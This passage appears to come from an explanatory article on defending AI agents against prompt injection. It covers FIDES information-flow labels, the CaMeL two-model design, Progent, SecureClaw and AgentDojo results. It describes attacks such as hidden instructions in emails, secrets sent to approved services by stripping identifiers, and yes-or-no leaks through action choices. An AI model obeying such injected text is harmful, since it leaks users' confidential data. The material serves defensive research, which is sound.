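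Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, go further and hide tools from the model until it needs them. An agent that is only summarising an email never sees a tool for sending one. If the user asks for a reply, the sending tool appears once two conditions hold:

1. The tool lies on a shortest or safest path from the current step to the user's goal.
2. A trusted source has confirmed the recipient, such as the user or the mail system's verified sender details.

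The text of an email can't satisfy the second condition. In tests with seven models on the researchers' own benchmark, this restriction stopped hidden instructions from triggering high-risk tools that the agent wasn't yet authorised to use. The protection failed when the researchers let injected text forge the confirmation. It also doesn't protect a tool that has already appeared, so a hidden instruction could still change the wording of an authorised reply.

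### An approved destination can receive the wrong data

The sample Slack rule has the same gap, because it restricts the recipient but not the content of the message. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to upload a status report to an approved service. A hidden instruction told the agent to send a secret to the same service, and a rule that checked only the destination let the secret through.

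The researchers then blocked any message containing a complete line from the file that held the secret. Two attacks got past this by sending the secret value without the name in front of it. A stricter rule, which specified exactly what the agent could publish, stopped both attacks in a separate test but also rejected two harmless reports because of their formatting. A version that ignored formatting differences fixed this, but they tried it in only four runs. All these tests were small and used a single model.

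### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control addresses this gap by recording who may receive each piece of data. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Microsoft researchers present a system called FIDES, which gives data a label with two parts:

- **Confidentiality:** the set of people who may read the data.
- **Integrity:** whether the data is trusted or untrusted.

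When a result is derived from several sources, only people who may read every source may read it, and it is only as trusted as its least trusted source.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to answer a supplier's email about prices. The assistant reads the email and the company's private contract with a rival supplier, then tries to send a reply.

| Data | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | Manager, company lawyer | Trusted |
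| The email | Manager, supplier | Untrusted |
| A reply based on both | Manager | Untrusted |

The manager is the only person in both sets of readers: {manager, lawyer} ∩ {manager, supplier} = {manager}. Before the assistant sends the reply, FIDES can apply two checks:

1. **Confidentiality.** Every recipient must be allowed to read the data. The supplier isn't, so FIDES refuses the call.
2. **Integrity.** Untrusted data must not have influenced the decision to make a consequential call, such as sending an email. The supplier's email may have influenced this one, so FIDES would refuse it for this reason too.

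The model can summarise, translate or encode the contract's prices without removing the label, because the label depends on what the model read, not on the words it wrote. This is the main advantage over content matching, which fails when the prices are rewritten in these ways.

The two checks protect against different things. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant send the supplier a foolish reply if only the first check were used, but the reply couldn't contain the contract. The second check alone would still allow the manager to deliberately send the supplier the contract, as long as no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

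### Keeping an outsider's text away from the planner

An ordinary agent keeps everything it reads in one context. Once it has read the supplier's email, the whole context is untrusted. The second check then blocks every later consequential call, so the manager couldn't even have the assistant send a simple acknowledgement.

FIDES and Google DeepMind's CaMeL both avoid this with a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. It uses two models. The planner can call tools but doesn't see untrusted text. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague on Slack, FIDES can work as follows:

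1. The planner calls the tool that reads the emails. FIDES stores their text and shows the planner only a placeholder.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise whatever the placeholder stands for. FIDES stores the summary behind a second placeholder.
3. The planner sends the contents of the second placeholder to the colleague named in the user's request.

A hidden instruction in an email can distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add another tool call.

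This is harder when the next step depends on the text, such as when a user asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The planner then needs some information about the email. The quarantined model's output can be limited to yes or no, which is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can allow that output to pass to the planner.

In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole plan as a short program, which runs in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL checks each call against the origins of the data in it. Because the planner writes the program before it sees any results, it has to know the format of every tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that its test agents needed these formats added to every tool description to work reasonably well. The formats are optional in MCP, so someone may have to write the missing ones.

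Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, also use placeholders for private data. An agent reading an invoice gets a reference number and a short summary with details such as the vendor, amount and due date. To send the invoice, the agent needs approval for the exact request, including the recipient and the version of the file. If an injected instruction later changes the recipient, the approval becomes invalid. The agent can still leak whatever is in the summary, so the system limits how much each summary contains.

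### What do the tests show?

Most researchers in this field use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated workplace, travel, banking and Slack environments. Attackers' instructions appear in the data that the tools return. The table shows results with and without each system's protection.

| System | Model and tasks | Successful attacks, off → on | Tasks completed without an attack, off → on |
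|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o, all environments | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o, all environments | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| SecureClaw | GPT-4o mini, all environments | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| CaMeL, rerun | GPT-5.2, banking | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 | 66.7% → 37.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models, tasks and attacks differ. The completion figures for FIDES are simple averages over the four environments. For CaMeL, "off" means that the data-flow checks were off but the two-model design was still in place, which explains why so few attacks succeeded.

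Progent has the best combination of security and usefulness in the table. Its 1.0% attack success rate comes from a test that imitated a careless user by automatically accepting every request for more permissions. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies instead, no attack succeeded. The researchers left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, which Progent isn't designed to stop. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, according to Singh and Srinivasa, probably because the agent could return to the user's task after Progent refused a malicious call.

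Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary planner subject to the same kinds of checks, which completed only 42%. Without any checks, the ordinary planner completed 84%, so a company that switched from it to FIDES with GPT-4o would have lost about two fifths of the tasks its agent could do. The loss was smaller with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, which completed 68% of tasks in the travel environment with FIDES, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

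CaMeL's developers originally reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which reran it on newer models, found a much larger drop in the banking environment, from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. The paper also cites a separate test in which CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 Slack tasks.

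Banking is a hard case for these checks because the right action often depends on what the agent reads. The FIDES researchers found this in 44% of the banking tasks but only 5% of the workplace tasks. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to summarise folders would probably lose much less from the checks than someone who asks it to do whatever an email requests.

Much of the protection also comes from making the plan before reading any data. In 97 of the banking environment's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, a plan that only summarizes recent payments has no step that sends money. Labels matter mainly in the other 47 combinations.

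### Is AgentDojo still a good test?

Recent models already resist AgentDojo's standard attacks fairly well. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested one of these attacks on two current models in the banking environment, and it never succeeded, even without an added defence. A strict list of approved payees therefore brought no measurable gain in security. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The test covered only 20 combinations of task and attack.

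The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and try again. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks designed to target Progent, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that Progent and CaMeL need tests against much stronger attackers who know the policy and keep optimising their attacks. Filters and trained models also seemed effective until researchers tested them this way. A check outside the model should hold up better because an attacker can't use a prompt to override its rules, but a badly written rule may still let an attack through.

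### Who writes the policies and labels?

A model can write the policy for each task, as in Progent, but it may allow too much or block something the user needs. Labels need even more preparation, because somebody has to decide who may read each file and which sources to trust. An assistant could copy the list of readers from a file's sharing settings, but those settings contain many oversharing mistakes, which would carry over to the labels.

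The FIDES test avoided part of this problem because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. If it labels calendar event titles as trusted and an outsider can write one, the labels give no protection against an instruction in a title.

The software that tracks labels can also have bugs. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's software treated untrusted data as trusted once the program inserted it into text. A program that put a supplier's words into a message template could therefore remove their untrusted label. A machine-checked proof rules out this type of error in the paper's own system.

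Running two models also uses more tokens (the units of text a model processes). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The overhead was 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version used so many tokens because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

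### When labels spread too far

A label can only become stricter as an assistant combines data. After reading the contract and the supplier's email, the assistant in the earlier example can send its notes only to the manager, even if the notes never mention the contract. Researchers call this label creep. In a long session with many connectors, an assistant may end up unable to send anything.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems of different sizes and layouts. The number of agents and the way they shared tools strongly affected how far labels spread, but no design could fully prevent the loss of usefulness.

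One remedy is to work out which sources influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way on an agent running a small model, with a miss rate of 3.9%. It kept the labels in almost all attack cases. But this replaces a fixed rule with an estimate, and an attacker may be able to find cases the estimate gets wrong.

The other remedy is to allow exceptions. Declassification releases particular confidential data, such as a contract's end date but not its prices. Endorsement treats particular untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents an agent that can include endorsements in its plan, which it writes before reading anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share that CaMeL completed with its checks on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

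In both of those attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did exactly what the user asked. Labels could not have distinguished the attacker's payment from the genuine one, because both would have come from the same untrusted file. They could have blocked the attack only if the system forbade all payments based on untrusted files. A person who checked the payee might have noticed the change.

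### What can still leak through permitted actions?

An outsider can learn confidential information from what an assistant does, even if no confidential text leaves. For example, an assistant might reply to a supplier only if a private contract allows early termination. The reply may contain nothing from the contract, but the supplier learns from receiving it that the contract allows early termination. FIDES tracks data that moves directly into a tool call, but it doesn't stop leaks through the assistant's choice of which calls to make.

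Each yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, but an attacker can ask for many. Seventeen answers are enough to identify any whole-euro salary from €0 to €131,071, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Costa and colleagues say that closing this channel would essentially mean that once the assistant had read anything confidential, it could take no action an outsider could see. They accept the smaller leak so that the assistant stays useful. Limiting the number of outgoing actions per session would slow the leak.

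Neither approach deals with a dishonest connector. Qu and colleagues point out that Progent and CaMeL both assume a tool does what its description says. Both systems would therefore have missed the secret recipient in the postmark-mcp case. Text can also bias an assistant without instructing it. For example, a supplier could fill a proposal with invented praise, and the assistant might recommend the proposal without making any forbidden call.

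### Who could use these systems now?

Companies have deployed little of this so far, partly because it has to be built into software they don't control. FIDES and CaMeL change how the planner works, so only the maker of a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude could add them. Progent is easier to add to an agent that a company builds itself. Its developers connected it to several agent frameworks, and it can also run as a proxy that checks calls to MCP servers without changing the agent's code. The proxy doesn't check calls to built-in tools that don't use MCP, which in many assistants would include web browsing.

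A company that uses a hosted assistant can still enforce fixed rules in an MCP gateway. But a gateway that receives only tool calls has no record of what the user asked for or which documents the model used, so it can't generate a new policy for each request or determine the label of a reply.
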